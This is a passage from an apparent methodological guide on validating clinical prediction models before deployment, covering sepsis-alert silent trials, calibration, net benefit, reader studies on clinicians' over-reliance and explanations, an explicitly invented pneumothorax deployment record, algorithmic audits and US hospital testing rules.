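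When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUC did not fall. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, it was 0.75. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before treatment, but the lactate result doesn't fit that conclusion. The precision of the alerts rose in the lactate analysis, so that analysis may have covered a group with more sepsis, in which patients are harder to tell apart.

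The typical warning came 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis, which may still be too late to help. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before onset, as defined in the same way.

A third group found a much less favourable result when it evaluated individual predictions instead of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently without local tuning. Using each patient's highest score, they obtained an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked at each hour whether a high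 score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, which meant that an early false alert could suppress a later true one, and the AUC fell to 0.53.

Dutta and colleagues also analysed individual predictions over eight hours, but obtained an AUC of 0.84. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged AUCs calculated separately for each hour after admission. If Dutta and colleagues instead pooled all hours, their model could achieve a higher AUC by predicting higher risk early in a stay, when most sepsis begins, without distinguishing between patients who arrived at the same time.

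### How to run a silent trial

Silent trials still lack formal guidance, and researchers report them in very different ways, according to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance, and its lead, Melissa McCradden, would like such trials to become mandatory (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*). The sepsis studies suggest this procedure:

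1. Fix the model version, the alert threshold and the definition of the outcome before the trial starts.
2. Store every score with its time and the inputs available at that moment. Later corrections to the record must not change them.
3. Have clinicians check a sample of outcomes against full patient records. Dutta and colleagues checked 35.
4. Record when doctors first acted on their own suspicion, and measure performance before that time.
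5. Count the alerts each ward would receive per shift, including repeats.
6. Plot performance over time. A sudden change may mean that a laboratory has renamed a test and the model no longer receives it.

Hospitals can also use the results of a silent trial to adjust the system before staff see it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British team used one to choose settings for its X-ray software and prepare the safety documents.

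### Why external results can mislead in both directions

A shortcut can survive external validation if the hospitals share the practice behind it. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that detects those orders can score well at many hospitals. Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions found strong performance for the original Epic model when they counted all predictions. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on chest drains could also generalise well. External validation exposes shortcuts that vary between hospitals, as in the COVID-19 X-ray models, but developers have to test for shared ones directly, for example on patients without a drain.

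A poor external result doesn't prove that a model relied on a shortcut either. Case mix, the range of patients a hospital treats, is another common cause. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters, the original Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The revised model had an eight-hour AUC of 0.90 in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, 0.82 on its wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive-care patients have abnormal readings, so those about to develop sepsis are harder to pick out.

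How the label is defined can matter just as much. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and obtained AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A hospital can investigate an imported model's low AUC by training a simple model on its own data. If the simple model also scores poorly, the local task is probably harder or the labels are unreliable. If it does much better, the imported model has probably learned relationships that don't hold at that hospital.

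### Calibration and the alert threshold

To draw a calibration plot, evaluators sort patients by predicted risk and divide them into groups, often ten. They then plot the proportion of each group who had the outcome against the group's average predicted risk. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimates risk.

Zech's network trained at Mount Sinai ranked NIH patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.717, but its calibration slope was 0.047, where 1 is ideal. On a calibration plot, that slope means the observed rate rises by only about half a percentage point when predicted risk rises by 10 points.

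If the predicted risks are all too high or too low by the same amount in log-odds, the hospital can correct them without retraining the model. For example, subtracting 0.81 from every patient's log-odds turns a risk of 20% into 10%. This correction doesn't change the AUC. If the slope is wrong, the hospital also has to multiply the log-odds by a constant. It should check the corrected model on patients whose data it didn't use to make the correction.

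The revised sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues treated the score as a probability, predicted and observed risks differed by an average of 5 percentage points, even though only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

Hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

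### Weighing true and false alarms with net benefit

AUC doesn't take into account how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit does, once clinicians choose a threshold probability t, the risk at which they would be equally willing to treat or not treat a patient. If t is 10%, they would accept nine unnecessary treatments to provide one that is needed. For N patients with TP true alarms and FP false alarms,

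Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, t is 10%, and a model raises 80 true and 270 false alarms. Its net benefit is

80/1,000 − (270/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05

This net benefit is equivalent to finding 50 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone gives 100 true and 900 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is also 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0. The model is better than either policy.

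The answer depends on t. This table keeps the same 350 alarms and changes only how clinicians weigh them:

| t | Use the model's alarms | Treat everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.074 | 0.082 | Treat everyone |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0 | Use the model |
| 20% | 0.013 | −0.125 | Use the model |
| 30% | −0.036 | −0.286 | Treat no one |

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, and the model's alert threshold usually changes with t. The curve is informative only if clinicians specify a realistic range for the treatment. A second look by a nurse may be worthwhile at a risk of 3%, whereas a drug with serious side effects may be worthwhile only at 30%.

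The formula also implies that net benefit is positive only if the proportion of alarms that are correct is greater than t. In the Mass General Brigham trial, 11% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 9 had sepsis, so alerts at that setting are worth having only if staff would act on a risk below 11%. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that the model offered a net benefit only when t was low.

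Net benefit assumes that clinicians act on every alarm and that treatment helps the patients who are ill. Past records can't confirm either assumption.

### How many patients a local validation needs

Calibration often needs more patients than AUC. The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases, O/E, which is 1 if the model predicts the right total. If a proportion π of N patients have the outcome, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

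√[(1 − π) / (Nπ)]

With 100 cases and a sepsis rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.098. If the true ratio is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 1.21, so the hospital couldn't rule out that the model's risks were off by nearly a fifth. With 400 cases, the interval narrows to between 0.91 and 1.10.

A hospital with 5,000 stays a year and the same sepsis rate sees 150 cases a year, so it would need almost three years to collect 400. By then, its patients, staff or laboratory methods might have changed.

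### One external test or repeated local ones

No clinical prediction tool is ever fully validated, according to *From bedside to bench* (2026), because patients and practices change. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (2025) likewise describes validation as a snapshot. Some researchers therefore want every hospital to test a model before using it and at intervals afterwards, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes this demand as growing.

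The sepsis results support them. Even after local tuning, the revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across hospitals, and its threshold for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37. A fifth hospital could not have predicted its own figures from any single external study. External studies are still useful for deciding which models are worth testing locally, and they have larger samples than one hospital can provide.

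Repeated validation is expensive for a small hospital, which needs staff to extract the data, match its test names to the model's inputs and review patient records. Checking more often also leaves fewer patients in each check. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), a children's hospital ran a six-month silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay, evaluating it every month. The trial included 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month, so chance alone could move the monthly results considerably.

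Small hospitals can share the work of validation. In the four-system sepsis study, each site ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results. Between full validations, a hospital can easily track the proportion of patients whose scores exceed the alert threshold and the proportion with missing inputs. Neither measure requires outcome labels, and a sudden change in either is a reason to investigate.

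The hospital should keep the data from its silent trial as a baseline, because clinicians' responses to the model will affect the outcomes in later validations.

### Contextual errors in models that answer in text

A model that writes advice can fail in ways that AUC and calibration don't measure. A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* discusses contextual errors, which are plausible answers that miss important information about the patient or the situation. For example, a model might recommend a scan that the hospital can't perform, or follow one specialty's guidelines when the patient's main problem belongs to another.

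Benchmark questions rarely expose such errors because they omit most local context. A hospital can look for these errors in a silent trial by asking its own clinicians to judge the model's answers against local guidelines, available drugs and the patient's circumstances. The clinicians can also repeat a case with one detail changed, such as the department or the distance to the nearest specialist, and check whether the advice changes when it should.

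### Reporting and appraising a validation study

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, including where the patients came from and how they defined the outcome and handled missing data. Both the four-system sepsis study and the Mass General Brigham trial followed it. A study can report every item and still have a poor design, so readers also need a way to judge its quality.

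PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, serves that purpose. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how evaluators tested it, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Applied to the original Epic model, these four areas raise the main problems that researchers later found:

| Area | Question for the original sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Participants and data | Did the development hospitals treat patients like ours? |
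| Predictors | Would each input, including antibiotics, be available before a doctor suspected sepsis? |
| Outcome | Do billing codes identify the right patients and the right time of onset? |
| Analysis | Did the evaluators count predictions made after treatment began? |

Reviewers can answer these questions only if developers publish enough detail. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (2026) reports that studies of cancer images scored an average of about 5.6 out of 10 on another quality checklist and often left the validation items incomplete.

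### Testing the model in use

Good results in a silent trial don't guarantee that patients will benefit. Clinicians may ignore the alerts, or respond to them without changing the outcome. Conversely, a model with weak results may still help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts from the original Epic model, which had performed weakly elsewhere. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if no lives were saved.

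A randomised trial can separate these explanations by comparing patients treated with and without the model over the same period. Researchers often randomise whole wards or clinicians, because a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may start treating others differently. The trial should measure deaths or complications among all eligible patients, not only those with a particular diagnosis, because the alerts could influence who receives that diagnosis.

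Most published trials report favourable results, but many are weak. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials. A review of 39 trials, cited in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026), found positive results in 77% but a low risk of bias in only 21%. Most of those 39 trials were single-centre, so a hospital elsewhere would still have to validate the model on its own patients.

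HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, but researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

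## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

Many developers hope that explanations will help clinicians accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. For example, a doctor should become suspicious if a heatmap for "collapsed lung" highlights a chest drain. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

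Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls avoiding both "appropriate reliance". The simplest measures are the share of wrong recommendations clinicians accept and the share of right ones they reject.

A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. If 45% of readers agree with a wrong answer, but 20% would have given the same answer unaided, the advice accounts for about 25 percentage points. Researchers therefore need readers who judge the same cases without help, or readers who commit to an answer before they see the advice. For drug doses, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured influence as (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial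 dose). This is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it fully.

Mistakes in the reference labels also distort measurements of over-reliance. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants over-relied on the model in 15.6% of readings when scored against the original labels for 50 images. The rate fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. Judging by the counts of reclassified readings, about half of this fall came from correcting the labels and the rest from dropping the ambiguous images.

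### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test, a randomised trial, in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. Each reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For every patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

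The first two cases had no AI input and provided a baseline. Miliard explains in *JAMA research* that the next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians were right in 73% of assessments at baseline. With the models' help, their accuracy changed as follows:

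| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points, to about 76% | +4.4 points, to about 77% |
| Biased | −11.3 points, to about 62% | −9.1 points, to about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points without heatmaps and by about 9 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the drop came from clinicians more often diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased.

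Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen heatmaps it considered obviously wrong, which highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. Clinicians would probably find subtler faults even harder to notice. But each participant saw only three biased predictions, and the participants were treating clinicians rather than radiologists. The trial shows that heatmaps did not protect clinicians like these from the model's errors, but training or a different kind of explanation might.

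*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in accuracy as evidence that transparency can be counterproductive. This overstates the result, because accuracy fell further without heatmaps.

Wrong suggestions make even experienced clinicians less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

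### Intensive-care doctors who rejected bad advice

Festor and colleagues obtained much better results in a simulated intensive care ward. Each of 38 physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, including the most important inputs and the predicted effect on mortality. The researchers had made up the six recommendations, two of which were unsafe.

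Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the first figure to 92%. The explanations may have contributed little. The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data glanced at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they looked at the explanations no more often when the recommendation was unsafe. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. Every physician saw the explanations, so the study can't show how many unsafe recommendations they would have stopped without them. The unsafe doses were also extreme by design, and physicians would probably stop a smaller share of subtle errors.

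A larger experiment tested advice that was often poor but not absurd. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so 31.8% of the time had they always followed the advice. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. These figures show that physicians can improve on bad advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

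### Higher accuracy without catching more errors

Explanations can raise clinicians' accuracy just by making them follow the model more often. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and explanations lead clinicians to accept an extra 5% of both its right and its wrong recommendations. The clinicians gain 4.5 correct answers and lose 0.5, so their accuracy rises by 4 points even though they catch fewer of the model's errors.

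In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers caution that the higher acceptance of correct advice is not evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

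In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from moles in 16 images each. The researchers' system explained its predictions with the visual signs that dermatologists use and marked where it found them. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% when they saw only the predictions to 82.7% when they also saw the explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

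The dermatologists always read the images without explanations first and then read the same images with them, so practice could account for some of the gain. They disagreed with the classifier in 109 of 753 readings without explanations and 95 with them, so some of the gain may also have come from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

Clinicians' average accuracy doesn't show how they perform when the model is wrong, but some studies report this separately. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants saw a heatmap and the model's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the model was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't.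 Their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which cases to check again.

### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but can't justify a decision about one patient. A doctor can't tell from a heatmap whether the model used the highlighted area sensibly, so the doctor has to rely on intuition. They wanted hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation in many populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that no marginalised group fares worse.

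Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They said post hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", because users feel better informed about the black box when they are not.

For heatmaps, Jabbour's trial supports the first part of Ghassemi's position. The second part needs a qualification, because validation can miss a shortcut that many hospitals share, such as a sepsis model's reliance on antibiotic orders. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that every model needs rigorous validation and that some uses also call for explanations.

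They also argue that the problem mostly affects data such as images. In a patient's record, an input such as "glucose" has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. This is plausible, but a clear input doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. A trial with tabular data and deliberately introduced errors would test the claim, which the heatmap trial doesn't do.

### Three replies

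**Explanations serve developers and auditors.** Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a clinical trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of death in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A developer who finds this can remove the variable, whereas a doctor at the bedside has only one patient to judge from and little time. The COVID-19 X-ray audit by DeGrave's team is good evidence that explanations help at this stage, although Adebayo's experiments show that even people with machine-learning experience can miss a shortcut they don't suspect. Ghassemi also accepts this use of explanations.

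One argument for explainability is that patients are owed reasons. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures require explainability when a model helps to allocate scarce medical resources. It also discusses the opposing view of the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first and notes that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. Of the 44 papers covered in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 27 held that explainability is not a requirement and 17 held that it is. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time.

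Reader studies can't decide what patients are owed, but tests of faithfulness can help show whether an explanation would give it to them. If a heatmap doesn't show what the model used, a doctor who passes it on has not given the patient the reason. The terms of a glass-box model are the actual calculation, so the argument that patients are owed the reason supports such models more strongly than it supports post hoc explanations.

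Jabbour's team tested only one explanation format, and better designs may work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own X-ray led to higher accuracy than comparisons with typical examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians, instead found more promising results for examples and named concepts. Only eight of those studies had a low risk of bias, so it is too early to rank the formats.

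An explanation can also direct the reader back to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and gave them advice that was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card showing where to look and which signs to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 in the other group.

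Clinicians who had the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Each group had 168 readings with wrong advice, so the difference is about nine readings and could easily be chance. The card changed how clinicians checked, but the study does not show that it helped them catch more errors.

### When a human check counts as a safeguard

Doctors may not catch most of a model's mistakes, even when they make the final decision. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians had the final say and were less accurate with the biased model than without help. How well their review protects against errors depends on how often they reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, and a hospital can't know either rate without measuring it.

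Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes/no answers and 100 are wrong. If clinicians reject half of the wrong answers and 5% of the 900 right ones, they correct 50 errors and introduce 45, which leaves 95. With this model, their review reduces the total number of errors only if the rejection rate for wrong answers is more than nine times the rate for right ones. The errors they correct and the errors they introduce may differ in how much they harm patients, so the hospital should also count them separately.

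If a model and a doctor each miss 10% of collapsed lungs, both will miss the same 1% only if their errors are independent. A small collapse in a patient without a chest drain may be hard for both to detect, so the share they both miss could be higher than 1%.

Many studies don't report the figures needed to tell whether clinicians catch a model's errors. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that most pathology studies that reported benefits from AI never examined whether pathologists kept their independent judgement when the AI's predictions were false.

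### A small reader study

A hospital could measure the check with 24 clinicians who would use the model and 60 past cases:

1. **Establish the right answers.** Ask specialists who will not take part to label the cases independently, and leave out those on which they disagree.
2. **Seed errors.** Give wrong advice on 12 cases, spread through the session. Use the model's own mistakes, including those its shortcuts cause, such as a missed collapsed lung without a drain. Begin with a few extra practice cases where the advice is right, so that readers don't start out suspicious.
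3. **Set up three arms.** Readers see no advice, the prediction alone, or the prediction with its explanation. Each clinician reads 20 cases in each arm, four of them from the seeded set, and never sees a case twice. Rotate the cases and the order of the arms between clinicians, to avoid the practice effect that may have influenced the dermatology study.
4. **Choose the outcomes in advance.** The main one is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject. Also record the share of right ones they accept, their accuracy on the same cases without advice, their confidence and the time they take.
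5. **Report each reader's results.** Over-reliance varied widely among the 51 participants in the study of labels, so a good average can hide a few clinicians who accept almost everything.

To learn whether clinicians use the content of an explanation, the hospital can also add cases with deliberately faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases by shuffling which feature went with which contribution. If clinicians accept advice just as readily with shuffled explanations, they probably find the explanations reassuring but aren't using their content.

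In this study, 20% of the advice was wrong, which is probably a higher rate than in practice, and clinicians may be more careful when they know they are being studied. So they would probably catch fewer errors on a busy ward.

Each arm has 96 readings of cases seeded with wrong advice. If clinicians reject half of the wrong recommendations, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points, or somewhat more because readings by the same person are correlated. That is precise enough to distinguish clinicians who catch half of the errors from those who catch nearly all of them. To reliably detect a 5-point benefit from explanations, the hospital would need about 1,600 such readings per arm, or nearly 400 clinicians with this design, so measuring a benefit that small would require a study across many hospitals.

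## Deciding whether to deploy

By this stage a hospital has results from shortcut tests, local validation, a silent trial and perhaps a reader study. These results can't be combined into a single number that settles the decision, so the hospital has to argue in writing that a particular use of the model is safe enough, and do it clearly enough that a critic can find the weakest step. The record should state the intended use, the known shortcuts and how the team tested each one, performance in the groups the model serves worst, the remaining risks, the conditions of use and who may stop the model.

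### An invented record for a pneumothorax detector

Every number in this example is invented. A hospital is considering a detector for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and has tested it on 4,000 of its own chest X-rays.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Move X-rays that may show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' reading list |
| Known shortcut | Chest drains. Adding a drain to 50 images raised the log-odds by 1.2 (95% interval 0.8 to 1.6) |
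| Tested, no large effect | Scanner make. AUC difference 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Not tested | X-rays taken in bed, because only 9 of them showed a collapsed lung |
| Overall performance | Finds 318 of 400 collapsed lungs (80%) and wrongly flags 260 of 3,600 other X-rays (7%) |
| Patients with a drain | Finds 230 of 240 collapsed lungs (96%) and wrongly flags 90 of 200 other X-rays (45%) |
| Patients without a drain (worst served) | Finds 88 of 160 collapsed lungs (55%, interval 47% to 63%) and wrongly flags 170 of 3,400 other X-rays (5%) |
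| Remaining risks | Untreated patients wait longer. Radiologists relax when they see no flag |
| Proposed conditions | Run the model only on X-rays without a drain. Radiologists still read every X-ray within the usual time |
| Who may stop it | Any radiologist on duty, at once. Only the hospital's AI committee may restart it |

The detector misses 72 of the 160 patients who most need a quick reading, even though its overall figure of 80% looks acceptable. Used without restriction, it would move 578 X-rays up the list. More than half of these (320) would show a drain, which means the patients' doctors have already acted.

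If the hospital had wanted the detector to clear X-rays without a radiologist, it should reject the model. Reordering a reading list is less dangerous, so the hospital could use the model with restrictions. If the software skips X-rays with a drain, the priority list shrinks to 258 X-rays, of which 88 (34%) show an untreated collapsed lung. Radiologists would reach those 88 patients sooner. The other 72 patients with an untreated collapsed lung would not be on the list and would wait slightly longer, because up to 258 X-rays could move ahead of theirs. The hospital would also need to know who has a drain when the X-ray arrives, and staff may record the procedure late.

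A hospital that bought the model can't repair it, but it can send the developer these results and set a target for the next version, such as finding 80% of untreated collapsed lungs. To allow for chance, the new version should score above the target when tested. In a test on 160 patients with untreated collapsed lungs, it would have to find about 86% of them for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 80%.

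On these numbers, the best choice seems to be restricted use while the developer attempts a repair, provided a reader study shows that radiologists examine unflagged X-rays as carefully as before. If they don't, the hospital should refuse the model until the developer has repaired it.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure that produces most of such a record. They define an algorithmic error as either an inaccurate output or a correct output from a clearly flawed process, because the latter signals a high risk of future errors. By this definition, a detector that flags a collapsed lung only because it detects the drain has made an error, even though the diagnosis is right. A failure mode is a tendency to malfunction repeatedly under certain conditions.

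The audit has five steps, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a general framework by Raji and colleagues:

1. **Scoping.** Define the intended use and the intended effect on care, and anticipate possible harms.
2. **Mapping.** Chart the people, data and equipment that could contribute to an error.
3. **Artifact collection.** Gather the documents and data that the auditors need.
4. **Testing.** Look through the errors for patterns, measure performance in subgroups, and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
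5. **Reflection.** Decide how to reduce each risk, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The auditors rank risks with an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. A team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. For the invented detector, a missed collapsed lung in an untreated patient might score 9 × 6 × 7 = 378, and a false alarm caused by a drain 3 × 7 × 2 = 42. Liu and colleagues warn that the method has problems with reproducibility and completeness, and that it should guide critical thinking rather than establish whether a model is acceptable.

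Developers and users both have a part in the audit. Only the developer can change the model, but the hospital controls where and how staff use it and can set hard-stop thresholds in advance for high-risk situations.

Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) published an audit of a hip fracture detector. According to the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the audit found several failure modes and a drop in sensitivity at the threshold the team had set beforehand. This kind of drop may not show up in the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

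### How many hospitals check their models

The best national figures on testing come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals by the American Hospital Association, which ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed. Among hospitals that used predictive models, these shares said they had evaluated them:

| Evaluation | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
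|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |

Another 15% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked for bias. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded.

A *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey gave lower figures for local testing: 61% for accuracy, according to MedTech Dive, and 44% for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These are close to ONC's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the difference is probably mostly due to how many models a hospital had to test to be counted.

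Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in 2025 and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. They do not report how many hospitals tested the models. Of the hospitals using AI for images, 73% got it only from sources other than their health record supplier, mostly outside companies or their own developers.

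Health systems can also mean different things by "tested". In interviews with 27 American health-system leaders in May and June 2026, 92% of organisations with third-party AI tools reported evaluating them, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated environment for doing so (TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*). For some, validation meant checking that a tool fitted the workflow. None of these surveys covered shortcuts, so they give at most an upper limit on how many hospitals look for shortcuts.

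The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn it. The certification covers governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education but does not validate individual products (Digital Health Insights, 2026), so a certified hospital may still be running a model that nobody has tested for shortcuts.

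### What American rules ask

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images, so the pneumothorax detector is a device. Another requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

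The FDA's final guidance on these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (version of 29 January 2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review criterion, but the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. A sepsis alert could therefore be a device even if it displays all its inputs.

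This criterion suits a glass-box model but offers less protection when it relies on a post hoc explanation. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians who could see the heatmaps still followed the biased model.

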